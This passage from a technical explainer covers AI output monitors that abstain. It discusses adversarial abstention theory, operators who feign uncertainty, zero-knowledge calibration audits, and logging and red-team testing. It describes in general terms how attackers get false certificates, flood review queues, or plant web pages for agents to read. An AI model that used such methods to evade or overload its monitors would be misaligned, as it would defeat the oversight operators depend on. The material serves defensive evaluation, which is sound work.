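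If a monitor gets no feedback, an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the learner examine a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before it decides where to abstain. The method looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training cases but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It abstains where the two disagree, then repeats the search.

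With *n* training cases and a batch of *n* inputs, the error rate on the batch plus the abstention rate on ordinary inputs is at most about √(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. If *d* is 10 and *n* is 100,000, that is 1 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for ordinary learning, where nobody tampers with the inputs. An operator who must release outputs immediately could still run such a check on each day's certificates and investigate suspicious clusters.

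These results concern false certificates. They do not protect against an adversary who overloads the fallback, because they do not penalize abstaining on an adversary's inputs. They also assume a rule of limited complexity, which is hard to establish for a language-model monitor, and mostly assume correct labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs and extends the approach to noisy labels, but only for cut-off rules.

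### When the operator is dishonest

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender labels their applications "uncertain" and sends them through a review so burdensome that many give up. The operator of an AI monitor could similarly hold all outputs on an unwelcome political topic.

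Feigned uncertainty shows up in calibration data because the model is right much more often than its confidence suggests. For example, it might assign 60 percent confidence to each of 1,000 decisions and get 950 of them right. This can happen when an operator lowers the model's confidence for a chosen group but keeps its answers accurate. The operator has reason to keep them accurate because accurate answers are useful and will pass an audit of accuracy.

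The researchers retrained models to do this and measured how accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) changed. The last column shows the gap between accuracy and confidence at the confidence level they had set for the targeted group.

| Task and targeted group | Share targeted | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1%, 2.3% | 9 points |
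| Loan repayment: under-35s with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9%, 2.9% | 11 points |
| Age from a photograph: white men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7%, 17.3% | 33 points |
| Object recognition: willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6%, 18.2% | 58 points |

Accuracy barely changed, while the expected calibration error (ECE) at least doubled. The willow result probably makes detection look too easy, because a more careful operator might raise the ECE less. Changing the confidence of 1 percent of the images can raise the ECE by at most 2 percentage points, but it rose by almost 12. Either the retraining also changed the model's confidence in other images, or the test data contained more willows than the table indicates.

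### Checking a model without seeing it

An operator may refuse to show an auditor its model, and the auditor has no reason to trust confidence scores that the operator could have invented. Confidential Guardian, also a chapter of Rabanser's thesis, addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

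1. The operator commits to a model cryptographically, so that it cannot swap in another one during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases.
3. The operator proves that the committed model produced the confidence score for each case.
4. The protocol computes the calibration gap in each confidence bin. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a limit set in advance.

The operator can't falsify this result, but the audit can miss dishonest abstention if the reference cases include too few people from the targeted group. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed cases from that group. The audit also examines only the model's confidence scores, which can remain perfectly calibrated even if the operator adds a separate rule to abstain whenever an output mentions a certain topic.

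Failing the audit does not prove dishonesty either, because many models are badly calibrated by accident. The best guard model in the 2026 comparison described earlier had an average ECE of 8.75 percent, so a dishonest gap of 9 points could easily go unnoticed. The direction of the gap helps distinguish dishonesty from accidental miscalibration, because feigned uncertainty makes a model underconfident rather than overconfident.

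The time and communication that the proof requires are a further obstacle for language models. The proof took less than a second per case for the income and loan models, but 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case for the model that estimates age. At that rate, an audit with 1,000 faces would take almost four days. Most guard models are much larger than that image model.

Abstentions can also harm a group even when nobody intends it. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method where the training data under-represents some people, because it could abstain on them disproportionately often.

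### What to log and test

The evidence on language-model monitors is limited. The experiments in this section used images and tables of personal data, and the theory covers much simpler classifiers. Akter and colleagues ran an adversarial test of their certifier for language-model outputs, but they corrupted the baseline the certifier compares against, not the text it judges. Operators therefore need to test their own monitors.

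For each abstention, the operator should log the source, the topic, the monitor's score and reason, what the fallback did, and any later reviewer verdict. The source should include any documents the agent was reading, because an attacker can write a web page that someone else's agent opens.

The overall abstention rate can hide an account that is flooding reviewers with cases. In the earlier example, a monitor abstained on 2 percent of 100,000 daily outputs, which gave reviewers 2,000 cases. If one account adds 2,000 outputs and forces the monitor to abstain on all of them, the queue doubles, but the overall rate rises only to 3.9 percent. The account's own rate of 100 percent is much easier to notice.

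Limiting how many reviews each source can use makes such a flood harder. With a limit of 20 a day, an attacker would need 100 accounts. Since an attacker may open that many, the operator should also limit the combined reviews that new accounts can use and reserve some review time for the most serious cases. Honest customers who write in a rare language may also reach the limit, so the operator should check who is reaching it.

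The fallback must not release outputs just because the review queue is full. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) warns that attackers can trigger a fallback consistently, so the fallback has to handle the full load of the system. Reviewers can rarely handle that much, but software can hold the excess. The surge tests described earlier should include a deliberate flood from a few sources, to check that outputs from those sources stay on hold and that other customers' cases still reach a reviewer.

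To test for false certificates, the operator can give one team a fixed number of attempts to get known unsafe outputs certified. When an attempt succeeds, the team should submit close variants of that output and count how many pass before anyone notices. A second team can try to make the monitor abstain on safe outputs. Reporting the two results separately shows whether the monitor has reduced false certificates only by becoming easier to overload with forced abstentions.

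An auditor can look for dishonest or uneven abstention by changing only a name or topic that should not affect the verdict and comparing abstention rates. Reviewers' verdicts provide a second check. A high share of safe outputs among the abstentions is not suspicious in itself, because a cautious monitor can be expected to produce one. In setting B of the earlier example, 96 percent of the undecided outputs were safe. The auditor should compare that share with the risk the monitor reported. If the monitor gave 1,000 outputs on one topic a 40 percent chance of being unsafe and reviewers found only ten unsafe ones, the operator should explain the discrepancy.
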